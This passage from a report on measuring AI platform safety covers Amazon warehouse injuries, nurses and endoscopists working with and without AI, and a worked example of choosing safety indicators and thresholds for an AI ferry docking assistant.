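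The Senate committee's figure for Prime Day injuries needs similar care. *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that the committee found 45 injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day 2019, including bruises and small cuts that Amazon did not have to report to OSHA. The figure is much more plausible as an annual rate, meaning the number of injuries per 100 workers if every week of the year were as bad, than as a count for the event itself, which would mean nearly half the workforce got hurt. As an annual rate, it works out at a little under 1% of workers injured that week.

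### Is pace the cause?

The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote the committee's final report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The report's most useful evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal study Amazon started in 2020. It looked at two temporary pandemic policies, which gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining them for being too slow. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that both policies lowered injury risk and that the study team asked Amazon to keep them. According to documents the committee cites, Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity.

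The company-wide injury rates fit this account. They were low in 2020, when Amazon relaxed its discipline, and rose by about 20% in 2021, after it returned to stricter monitoring. Amazon attributes the rise to the large number of new people it was training. Both explanations could be true, and annual rates can't separate them. Soteria is stronger evidence, if the committee has described it fairly, because its staff could see Amazon's internal data.

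A second study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a 10-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Someone who picks 300 items an hour, with one such movement per item, would reach that limit after about six and a half hours. The Senate committee says that Amazon never enforced the limit and that workers regularly exceeded it.

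Amazon rejects the report's main premise. It says that the documents are out of date (Engadget, *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*) and that a pilot of Elderwand's proposed intervention was "ineffective" (Carrier Management, 2024). An intervention can fail even when the hazard is real, for example if it slows people down too little. Others could judge the pilot's result if Amazon published the data.

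Regulators have had mixed results against Amazon. The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* describes how Washington State's labour department inspected a warehouse in Kent, concluded that the pace of work there increased the risk of injury, and fined Amazon $60,000. A judge later dismissed similar claims by the department, and in a settlement OSHA withdrew all but one of its own citations over strain injuries, according to Amazon. The dismissal and settlement support Amazon's legal position, but they don't measure how injuries change with the pace of work.

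The evidence that the pace of work contributes to injuries is fairly strong. It includes the rise in strains at robotic centres during busy periods, the internal studies and the workers' own accounts. The evidence that robots are to blame is weaker. A robot maker quoted by Supply Chain Dive argued that the pressure comes from customers who want fast delivery. Amazon could in principle keep the robots and lower the targets, and some of the 40% reduction in severe injuries might well remain.

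### What to record about the workers

A measure of operator outcomes in a robotic warehouse should start with injuries by severity, listing lost-time, light-duty and other cases separately, with the number of days for each. Separate figures would show when injuries move from one group to another. Strains should also be reported separately, since they make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries.

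The injury rate should be injuries per hour worked, calculated for each site and each week, so that busy and quiet weeks are comparable. Injuries per package can appear alongside it for people deciding whether to automate, but shouldn't replace it.

Injury records are also incomplete. In an online survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69% said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion (Fortune, 2023). People in pain may have been more willing to answer the survey's 98 questions, so the true share could be lower. Even half that share would be far above the recorded injury rate, though the survey figure also includes exhaustion. Asking a random sample of workers a short, anonymous question about pain every few months would cost little and would detect strain before it became a recordable injury.

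Pace is the leading indicator, and Amazon's scanners already collect much of the data. A team that averages 250 items an hour may include people handling 400, so the share of shifts in which a worker exceeds a limit such as Elderwand's 1,940 movements is more useful than the average. That share would become a safety performance indicator if it had an agreed threshold and were tied to a claim in a safety case that the job does not injure people's backs.

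Turnover affects how to interpret all of these figures. APM Research Lab puts turnover in US warehouses generally at 59% in 2020 and 49% in 2021. High turnover can raise the injury rate because new workers may have more accidents, as Amazon argued was the case in 2021. It can also lower the recorded injury rate if people with slowly developing strain leave before anyone records an injury. If 20 of a site's 100 workers develop back pain in a year and 15 of them leave without reporting it, the site records five injuries and hires 15 healthy replacements. To detect this, the company would have to break injuries down by length of service and ask people who leave whether pain was a reason.

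Amazon could also test the effect of pace directly by lowering targets at randomly chosen robotic sites for six months, leaving targets at the others unchanged, and comparing strains per hour worked. Its US network employs the equivalent of more than half a million full-time workers, so it has enough injuries to get a clear answer quickly. The same trial would show how much the slower pace reduced output.

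## Clinicians with AI: when it is wrong and when it is absent

Amazon's robots mainly change physical work, but AI that gives advice can change how well people judge, and injury records don't capture that. Some of the best direct measurements come from hospitals, where researchers have compared how clinicians perform with AI, without it and when it is wrong. Hospital AI often runs inside other equipment, such as patient monitors and the video systems doctors use to examine the bowel. The equipment and staff together form a platform, and the clinicians are its operators.

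### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

In an Ohio State University experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which hospital patients were heading for an emergency. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant worked through ten patient cases, using a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI notes marking the relevant data, and both.

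*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study in which participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they rated emergency patients high and the rest low. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

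A fall of more than 100% makes sense if performance means the gap between nurses' ratings of emergency patients and their ratings of other patients. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, and that a misleading AI changes those averages to 5 and 5.5. The gap falls from 3 points to −0.5, a drop of about 117%, and the nurses are now slightly more worried about the patients who are safe. Morey and colleagues do report that misled participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

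The AI made some of its errors on cases that nurses working alone found easy. Nurses working with the AI got these cases wrong too, although in principle they should have been able to correct it. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that they had not been lazy or knowingly left the decision to the AI.

The AI's notes did little to help participants spot bad advice, which is why designers often add explanations. Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the marked data did not support it. The notes on their own had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong.

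Students made up 97% of the participants. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how qualified staff would differ. The participants also rated past cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient or ask a colleague. The largest effects come from the extremes of AI performance, so they don't show how much harm a real predictor would do over a month, which depends on how often it misleads people that badly.

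### Testing people and AI together

The Ohio State group calls its method Joint Activity Testing. The testers choose cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it does poorly and some where it fails. People judge the cases with and without the AI, and the testers report human performance at each level of AI performance instead of averaging across levels. Morey and colleagues have used the method in several fields since 2020. Every tool they tested had looked impressive on its own, but every test revealed a serious weakness.

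An invented example shows what an average can hide. People working alone make errors in 10% of cases. They then get an AI that is right in 95% of cases:

| | Share of cases | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| AI wrong | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 7.75% |

The average error rate with AI is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%. It has fallen by more than a fifth, even though the error rate in the cases the AI gets wrong has risen sixfold.

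In 10,000 such cases, the AI prevents 475 errors in the first group and adds 250 in the second. This reduces total harm if all errors are equally harmful. But if errors in the second group do more than 1.9 times as much harm on average as those in the first, the AI does more harm than good. This could happen if, for instance, the AI tends to fail on patients with rare and dangerous conditions.

The benefit also depends on the AI staying accurate. With these figures, people do worse with the AI than without it once it is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. The error rate could easily exceed that at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, and staff would have no obvious sign of it.

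A test on 200 randomly chosen cases would include only about ten that the AI gets wrong, too few to reveal much about such cases. Testers therefore need to select cases that the AI gets wrong, then weight the results by how often such cases occur in practice.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about people working with AI. Radpour agrees that testers should judge the pair together, and argues that even a mediocre AI can add safety because a hazard gets through only if both the person and the AI miss it. If a person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards.

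The calculation assumes that people always act on a correct warning and look just as hard when the AI is silent. Suppose silence reassures them, so that they miss 60% of the hazards the AI misses. The pair then misses 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all hazards, hardly better than the 20% the person would miss alone. Radpour calls uncritical deference the most dangerous case but expects errors to stay largely independent when the AI only advises. In the nursing experiment, the AI only advised, but the participants' errors still depended on the AI's. Asking nurses to record a judgement before they see the prediction might keep the errors more independent, but it would take time and need testing.

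Joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, and it requires people who know how to design the scenarios. Most of the group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. Morey and colleagues also warn against simply patching each failure that a test finds, because no test covers everything and a patch can introduce new faults. They prefer designs that help people notice and recover from AI errors in general.

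### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The nursing experiment measured what happens when AI is wrong. A Polish study looked at doctors working without AI after they had got used to it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel for polyps, using a camera on a flexible tube. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026). Detection AI analyses the live video while the endoscopist watches, and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

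The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It is a leading indicator, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced detection AI in late 2021. After that, colonoscopies were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

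According to the counts in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients and between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

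Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection of the most dangerous growths, but they suggest that endoscopists were mainly missing smaller or less advanced ones.

### Did the endoscopists lose skill?

Chance would rarely produce a fall this large, but something other than AI could have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the centres did 795 colonoscopies before introducing AI and 1,382 after. Endoscopists with 74% more work may have been tired or hurried. The study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have tested this explanation directly.

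The later group of patients also had a smaller share of women, 55% compared with 62% in the earlier group. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall harder to explain. Other differences between the groups could have lowered it. Zhou points out that it is unclear from the study whether the centres randomly assigned all the later patients to the group without AI.

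Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This may be regression to the mean. A centre whose rate is unusually high for three months by chance will tend to have a lower rate in the next three, whatever equipment it installs.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the AI to draw a box. Other researchers had found that endoscopists' eyes move less across the screen when they use detection AI. A lost skill and a bad habit have the same result for a patient examined without AI, but a doctor who has lost a skill needs practice, while one with a bad habit may need only a reminder that the AI is off.

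van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is missing or misleading. In a reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as generating a hypothesis and call for rigorous trials to test it.

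### Detection with the AI on

Most trials show that endoscopists find more adenomas with AI. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. In a smaller Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), the rates were 59.1% and 46.6%.

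Not every hospital has seen this benefit. Zhou's hospital in California tried detection AI for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026) reports a trial at centres that already had high detection rates, where AI did no worse than standard colonoscopy but did not significantly raise the rate. Most of the extra adenomas found with AI were tiny.

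Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the adenoma detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI that raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view may not prevent more cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that detection AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that the AI leads doctors to remove roughly 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancer.

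The combined trials imply a relative gain of about 21%, which would raise the Polish starting rate from 28.4% to 34.4% when the AI is on. If the rate falls to 22.4% when the AI is off, the average drops below 28.4% only if the AI is off for more than half of all colonoscopies. On these figures, a hospital that uses AI nearly all the time would still find more adenomas overall than before it adopted AI, but it would find fewer in patients examined during an outage.

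Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists in some trials may have used AI with one patient and worked without it on the next. If using AI made them worse at working without it, those trials would overstate its benefit. If every comparison group in the 44 trials had suffered the same 21% relative fall in detection rate as the Polish endoscopists, their original rate would have been about 46.5%, higher than the 44.7% achieved with AI, and there would be no real benefit. This is an extreme case, because many endoscopists in those trials may have had little previous experience with AI. Zhou considers the idea hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

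### Later studies from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the team compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, while the others did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI.

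In their letter, Henry and East note that endoscopists in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by directing them to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports invasive cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. For high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, the rates were 4.6% and 3.0%.

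Those percentages probably use the wrong denominator for this purpose. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3% of patients. The published percentages fit better as shares of the growths found, if there were about 1,700 growths without AI and 2,300 to 2,400 with it. Finding many more small growths makes the serious ones a smaller share, even if doctors find the same number of serious ones. High-grade adenomas were almost equally common per patient, at 79 cases without AI and 72 with it. The difference in cancers remains, but the numbers are small, and the team points out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, which makes them hard to overlook. It considers unmeasured differences between the patients a more likely explanation.

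A Norwegian trial tested the same endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is easier to record than adenomas because it doesn't require a laboratory result:

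| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. The group's average rate was higher after removal than at the start, but this average was pushed up because three endoscopists with below-average starting rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Adjusting for who did each examination removed almost all of the difference. These endoscopists were also gaining experience over about two years, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

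The experienced group is the closer comparison with the Polish study, and its rate did not change significantly. But the confidence interval is compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 31% after the AI was removed, so it doesn't exclude a fall of five percentage points.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, and any effect may fade once the AI is gone. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their detection without it did not decline. The conflicting Polish and Norwegian results come from overlapping teams, since Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. It is also unclear how AI affects trainees' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach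 and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures among endoscopists who had trained with AI, but compared only six people.

One study so far suggests that AI weakens experienced endoscopists' unaided detection, but two with longer follow-up found no such effect. This gives a hospital reason to check whether its own staff have lost skill, without assuming that they have.

### Pilots, drivers and plant operators

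Budzyń and colleagues cite aviation as a field where automation has weakened manual skill. In the study they refer to, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots use automation for most of their flying hours, but they also make far fewer landings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of less practice.

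Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A test of manual landing alone would have missed these problems.

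The nursing result seems most likely to apply to people who see both the AI's conclusion and the same kind of information it uses. Morey and colleagues imagine a nuclear plant where an AI filters alarms and labels a slow drop in coolant pressure as harmless. The control-room operator, like the nurse, could find the danger in the raw readings but has a reason not to look. A remote assistant who answers questions from a robotaxi is in a similar position if the car displays its own best guess.

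The size of the effect does not carry over to other jobs. Nurses followed bad predictions, whereas pilots often ignore correct collision advisories, so people can rely on AI too much or too little depending on the job.

These jobs also differ in how soon people learn of their errors. A pilot who drifts off course sees it on the instruments within seconds, but an endoscopist may never learn about a missed adenoma, because any cancer could take years to appear. People have less chance to correct a bad habit when they don't find out about their errors. Plant operators fall in between, since a wrong action may show up in minutes or stay hidden behind other automatic controls.

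When detection AI is off, the endoscopist knows from the start and can take extra time. A driver may have to take over from the software at 65 mph after months of using it, and may not have been watching the road. A colonoscopy study can't measure that sudden handover. Drivers also lack the regular simulator checks that airline pilots have, so a decline in their skill could go unnoticed for longer.

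### AI right, AI wrong and AI off

Operators of any platform that gives advice or takes over part of a task need testing in three conditions:

| Condition | What the operator gets | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct advice or control | The same cases without AI |
| AI wrong | Missed dangers and false alarms, some obvious and some subtle | The same cases without AI |
| AI off | No AI, sometimes after losing it partway through | Results from before the AI arrived |

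An organisation should report the three results separately, because they can move in different directions. In the invented example, a better AI might cut its errors from 5% of cases to 2%, while people's error rate in the cases it got wrong rose from 60% to 80%. The average error rate would fall from 7.75% to 6.5%, even though staff had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

The cases where the AI is wrong should include both false alarms and missed deterioration. A false alarm gives a nurse something to investigate, while a "low risk" rating for a deteriorating patient gives the nurse a reason to move on. Testers should also avoid planting so many errors that participants begin to distrust all of the AI's output, since that would make them look more vigilant than they are at work.

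For the third condition, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in simulation or during routine work, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* also includes requirements for maintaining competence.

An endoscopist's routine work produces too little data to assess them individually. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. With 100 colonoscopies, the margin of error on a single endoscopist's rate is about nine percentage points, which is larger than the fall. Testing endoscopists on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every adenoma would give far more information per hour of their time. The hospital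 could use the same recordings to test how endoscopists respond when the AI misses an adenoma, without putting patients at risk.

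## How to choose a set of metrics

An organisation can avoid many measurement problems by choosing its metrics before it switches the AI on, and by starting from the harm the platform could do instead of the data it already has. The procedure has eight steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Write the safety claims.
3. Give each claim an indicator, a denominator and a threshold.
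4. Pair each operational target with a measure of the harm it could cause.
5. Add measures of what happens to the operators.
6. Record a baseline before deployment.
7. Calculate how long each metric would take to detect a change.
8. Decide who collects the data and what each threshold triggers.

Suppose a company has 20 ferries that each dock 30 times a day, for a total of 219,000 dockings a year. It buys an AI docking assistant that measures the distance to the quay with cameras and laser scanners. The assistant controls the engines and rudders over the last 200 metres, while the captain watches and can take over by moving a lever. The company hopes to cut the average docking time from 4 minutes to 3.5.

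### Losses, hazards and assumptions

The losses here are deaths and injuries on the ferry, on the quay or in small boats nearby, and serious damage to the ferry or the quay. Hazards are conditions that can lead to a loss, such as reaching the quay too fast, moving while people are crossing the ramp, getting too close to a small boat, or leaving the captain too little time to take over. A hazard missing from the list will probably have no metric later. Hazard analysis is also the first step in the safety assessment that the National Academies describe.

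System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a hazard could arise. It models a platform as layers of controllers, each of which keeps some process within limits. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to reverse the engines, they are:

- The assistant doesn't reverse as the ferry nears the quay.
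- It reverses when the ferry needs forward thrust to hold its position in a crosswind.
- It reverses too late.
- It stops reversing while the ferry is still moving forward.

The analyst then works out how each of these could happen. The assistant might give the wrong command because rain makes the quay look further away than it is, or it might give the right command but the engines respond slowly. If the captain takes over just as the assistant starts to reverse, two sensible commands can together cause an accident even though no part is broken.

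Each safeguard depends on assumptions, and these are a good source of leading indicators. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, proposed this approach, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) give leading indicators a chapter in their *STPA Handbook*. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) summarise the reasoning: accidents occur when assumptions are wrong, either from the start or because something changed. The steps are to identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and their assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do. For the ferries, some of the results would be:

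| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The distance estimate is within half a metre, even in rain | Share of wet dockings with a larger error |
| The engines reverse within two seconds of a command | Share of commands that take longer |
| The captain watches the quay over the last 100 metres | Share of dockings with a long look away |
| Deckhands wait for the all-clear before lowering the ramp | Early ramp-lowerings per 10,000 dockings |

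The last assumption might be true in the first month but not a year later. Once deckhands have seen the assistant stop the ferry perfectly a few thousand times, they may start lowering the ramp a little early. This would improve the ferry's timekeeping without any change to the software.

Other assumptions are impossible to check before deployment. The National Academies give the example of software that detects unfamiliar objects. Its test results are valid only if the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those it will have to detect later, which nobody can know in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore describes monitoring as a way to check that design assumptions stay valid throughout a system's life. Some of this monitoring can be automatic. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for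 In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes a process for designing software monitors from the hazards and unsafe control actions that STPA identifies.

### Claims, denominators and thresholds

Next, the company writes safety claims that data could show to be false. For example, "The assistant detects small boats early enough to stop" is a good claim because someone can count the boats it detected too late, whereas "The assistant docks safely" is too vague.

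UL 4600 makes SPIs a mandatory part of the safety case. The standard is for products that operate without human supervision, so it wouldn't strictly apply to the ferries, but the company can use its method. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that a claim can be false even when its SPI is within the threshold. If the ferry's sensors and the people reviewing the video both miss a kayak, the SPI for small boats will not change.

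The standard requires more than lagging indicators. It highly recommends comparing the harm that leading indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred, and adjusting the indicators if they were wrong. Companies must also link SPI data to the system version that produced them, and consider with each software update whether the SPIs need to change. These two requirements would help with the problem Koopman raised about Waymo, where years of driving by older software revealed little about a new release.

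UL 4600 lets the company decide how safe is safe enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, which gives whoever writes the safety case a lot of latitude. A ferry company could stay within every threshold because it set them too loosely, so someone outside the company should review the thresholds.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, include a stated exposure in their definition of an indicator. The exposure should match the hazard, so for small boats it is the number of encounters with them, just as for Waymo it is the number of encounters with stopped school buses.

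Different conditions may need separate rates. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, lets the probability of failure vary with the situation. Suppose 10% of dockings happen in strong crosswinds, where there are 5 hard contacts per 10,000 dockings, and the rest happen in calmer weather, where there are 0.56. The overall rate is about 1 per 10,000. If the assistant cuts the calmer-weather rate to 0.06 but raises the crosswind rate to 7, the overall rate falls by about a quarter, even though hard contacts in strong crosswinds have become 40% more likely. The National Academies also conclude that general performance metrics are not usually enough to evaluate safety, and call for research on metrics for specific scenarios and tasks.

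Some quantities are impossible to measure directly while the platform is running. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. The car can't count the people it didn't see, so engineers may use a proxy, such as the vision model's uncertainty, together with the weather and time of day. The ferries could record how often two separate detectors disagree about whether a boat is ahead. If both make the same mistake, they will agree, so people still need to review some of the video.

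### Pairing targets with harms

Faster docking is useful unless the ferry saves the time by approaching too fast. The company should report docking time alongside approach speed, and punctual departures alongside how often the ramp is lowered too early. The same manager should be responsible for both numbers in a pair. Otherwise one manager will push for speed while another only reports the risks it creates.

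Metrics for operators should cover deckhands as well as captains. Saving half a minute per docking frees 15 minutes a day on each ferry. If the company uses that time to add a sailing, deckhands will handle the heavy mooring lines more often. Injuries and reports of pain per hour worked would show the effect of this extra handling, which docking time does not measure.

The company needs to measure captains' attention, takeover time and ability to dock by hand. It can test these in a simulator with the AI working correctly, making errors and switched off, as described for clinicians. Captains should also rate their workload separately for calm and difficult dockings.

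### Recording a baseline

The company should install the sensors some months before it switches on the assistant, so that the same instruments measure both the captains and the AI. If it counted hard contacts from captains' reports before deployment and from motion sensors afterwards, the count would probably rise even if docking had become safer. The baseline should include a winter, when wind and darkness make docking harder.

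During this period the assistant can run in "shadow mode", where it calculates what it would do but doesn't control anything. This is a safe way to find gross errors, but it doesn't show how captains would behave with the assistant in control.

After deployment, the company could have captains dock by hand on randomly chosen days. This would give it a comparison in the same season with the same crews, and would keep captains in practice. The company would still need the original baseline, because using the assistant may make captains worse at docking by hand.

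### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose captains have one hard contact in every 10,000 dockings:

219,000 / 10,000 = 21.9 hard contacts a year

If the assistant halves the rate, the company can expect 10.95. Actual counts will vary by chance. If hard contacts are independent, the probability of k of them in a year with an average of m is:

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

The chance of 14 or fewer hard contacts in the first year is 5.0% if the assistant changes nothing (m = 21.9) and 86% if it halves the rate (m = 10.95). The company can therefore decide in advance to count a result of 14 or fewer as evidence of an improvement. The 86% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change of that size.

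One year of data is therefore about enough to test for a halving, but only if the company already knows the old rate accurately. If the baseline also comes from a single year, it is subject to chance too, and the power falls to roughly 60%. With three years of comparable records as the baseline, the power is about 77%. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect, and an assistant that cut hard contacts by 20% would pass the test only about a quarter of the time.

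Severe accidents are too rare for the company to judge the assistant by counting them. At one per 5 million dockings, the company can expect one about every 23 years. Even if the assistant made them ten times as likely, the chance of a first year without one would be about 65%. By the rule of three, showing that the new rate is no worse than the old would take 15 million dockings without a severe accident, or 68 years. Only leading indicators can tell the company anything about severe accidents in time to be useful.

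Suppose one docking in 200 involves a fast approach, in which the ferry is still moving at more than 1 metre per second when it is 20 metres from the quay. That gives about 91 a month. A 50% rise would take the average to 137, and the company would almost certainly notice within a month.

The same arithmetic helps set the thresholds. At the old rate, there would be about 1.8 hard contacts a month. An alarm set at four would go off by chance in 11% of months, or more than once a year. An alarm set at six would do so in only 1% of months, but if the rate of hard contacts doubled, it would take six months to go off, on average. For an event this rare, no threshold can both detect an increase quickly and avoid frequent false alarms, which is another reason to track fast approaches.

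These calculations assume that events are independent. If one badly lit berth or one broken sensor causes a run of hard contacts, chance variation will be larger and the company will need more data.

### Deciding who collects the data and who acts

Schubert and colleagues recommend naming the people responsible for each part of this work. Safety engineers define what needs measuring, specialists in each function explain how it can fail, system engineers know how the parts connect, and a coordinator keeps a record everyone can understand. They developed these roles after communication problems in their own project on automated vehicles. For the ferries, the specialists should include captains and deckhands, who are more likely to know, for example, which berth has glare on winter afternoons.

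The logs have to be detailed enough for analysts to tell one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad describe a US trial of connected cars in which the vehicles recorded data ten times a second, along with video. Analysts later reviewed the records and added details such as the weather and road layout. They sorted the cars' warnings into valid alerts and false alarms, and identified missed alerts. The ferry company should keep similar records for every hard contact and takeover, and for a random sample of ordinary dockings.

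The company also needs to agree in advance on what to do when a metric crosses each threshold. Ratiu and colleagues give a range of actions, from slowing the vehicles down, through keeping them out of certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. The person with the power to suspend the assistant shouldn't also be responsible for the timetable.

Here is the finished set of metrics:

| Metric | Type | Threshold | Action |
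|---|---|---|---|
| Average docking time | Operational | Under 3 minutes | Fleet manager checks for rushed approaches |
| Fast approaches per 1,000 dockings | Leading SPI | Over 7 in a month (baseline 5) | Safety manager lowers the assistant's speed limit |
| Hard contacts per month, at about 18,250 dockings | Lagging SPI | 6 or more | Safety manager suspends the assistant at affected berths |
| Distance errors over 0.5 m per 1,000 wet dockings | Leading SPI | Over 2 in a month | Captains dock by hand in rain until the supplier finds the cause |
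| Late detections per 100 encounters with small boats | Leading SPI | Over 1 | Captains dock by hand in busy harbours |
| Early ramp-lowerings per 10,000 dockings | Leading SPI | Any | Safety manager interviews the crew and reviews the timetable |
| Share of sampled dockings in which the captain looks away for over 2 seconds | Operator | 5 points above baseline | Captains and safety manager review shifts and alerts |
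| Slowest takeovers in simulator tests with AI errors | Operator | Too slow to stop the ferry | Captain retrains before using the assistant again |
| Contact speed when docking by hand | Operator | Clear rise from the captain's own baseline | Captain docks by hand more often |
| Crew injuries and pain reports per 200,000 hours worked | Operator | 20% above baseline for a season | Company reduces sailings or adds deckhands |

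Average docking time has a lower limit because an unusually fast average is more likely to reflect rushing than good software. Agreeing on the thresholds before anyone sees the results matters more than their exact values.

### Updating confidence as data arrive

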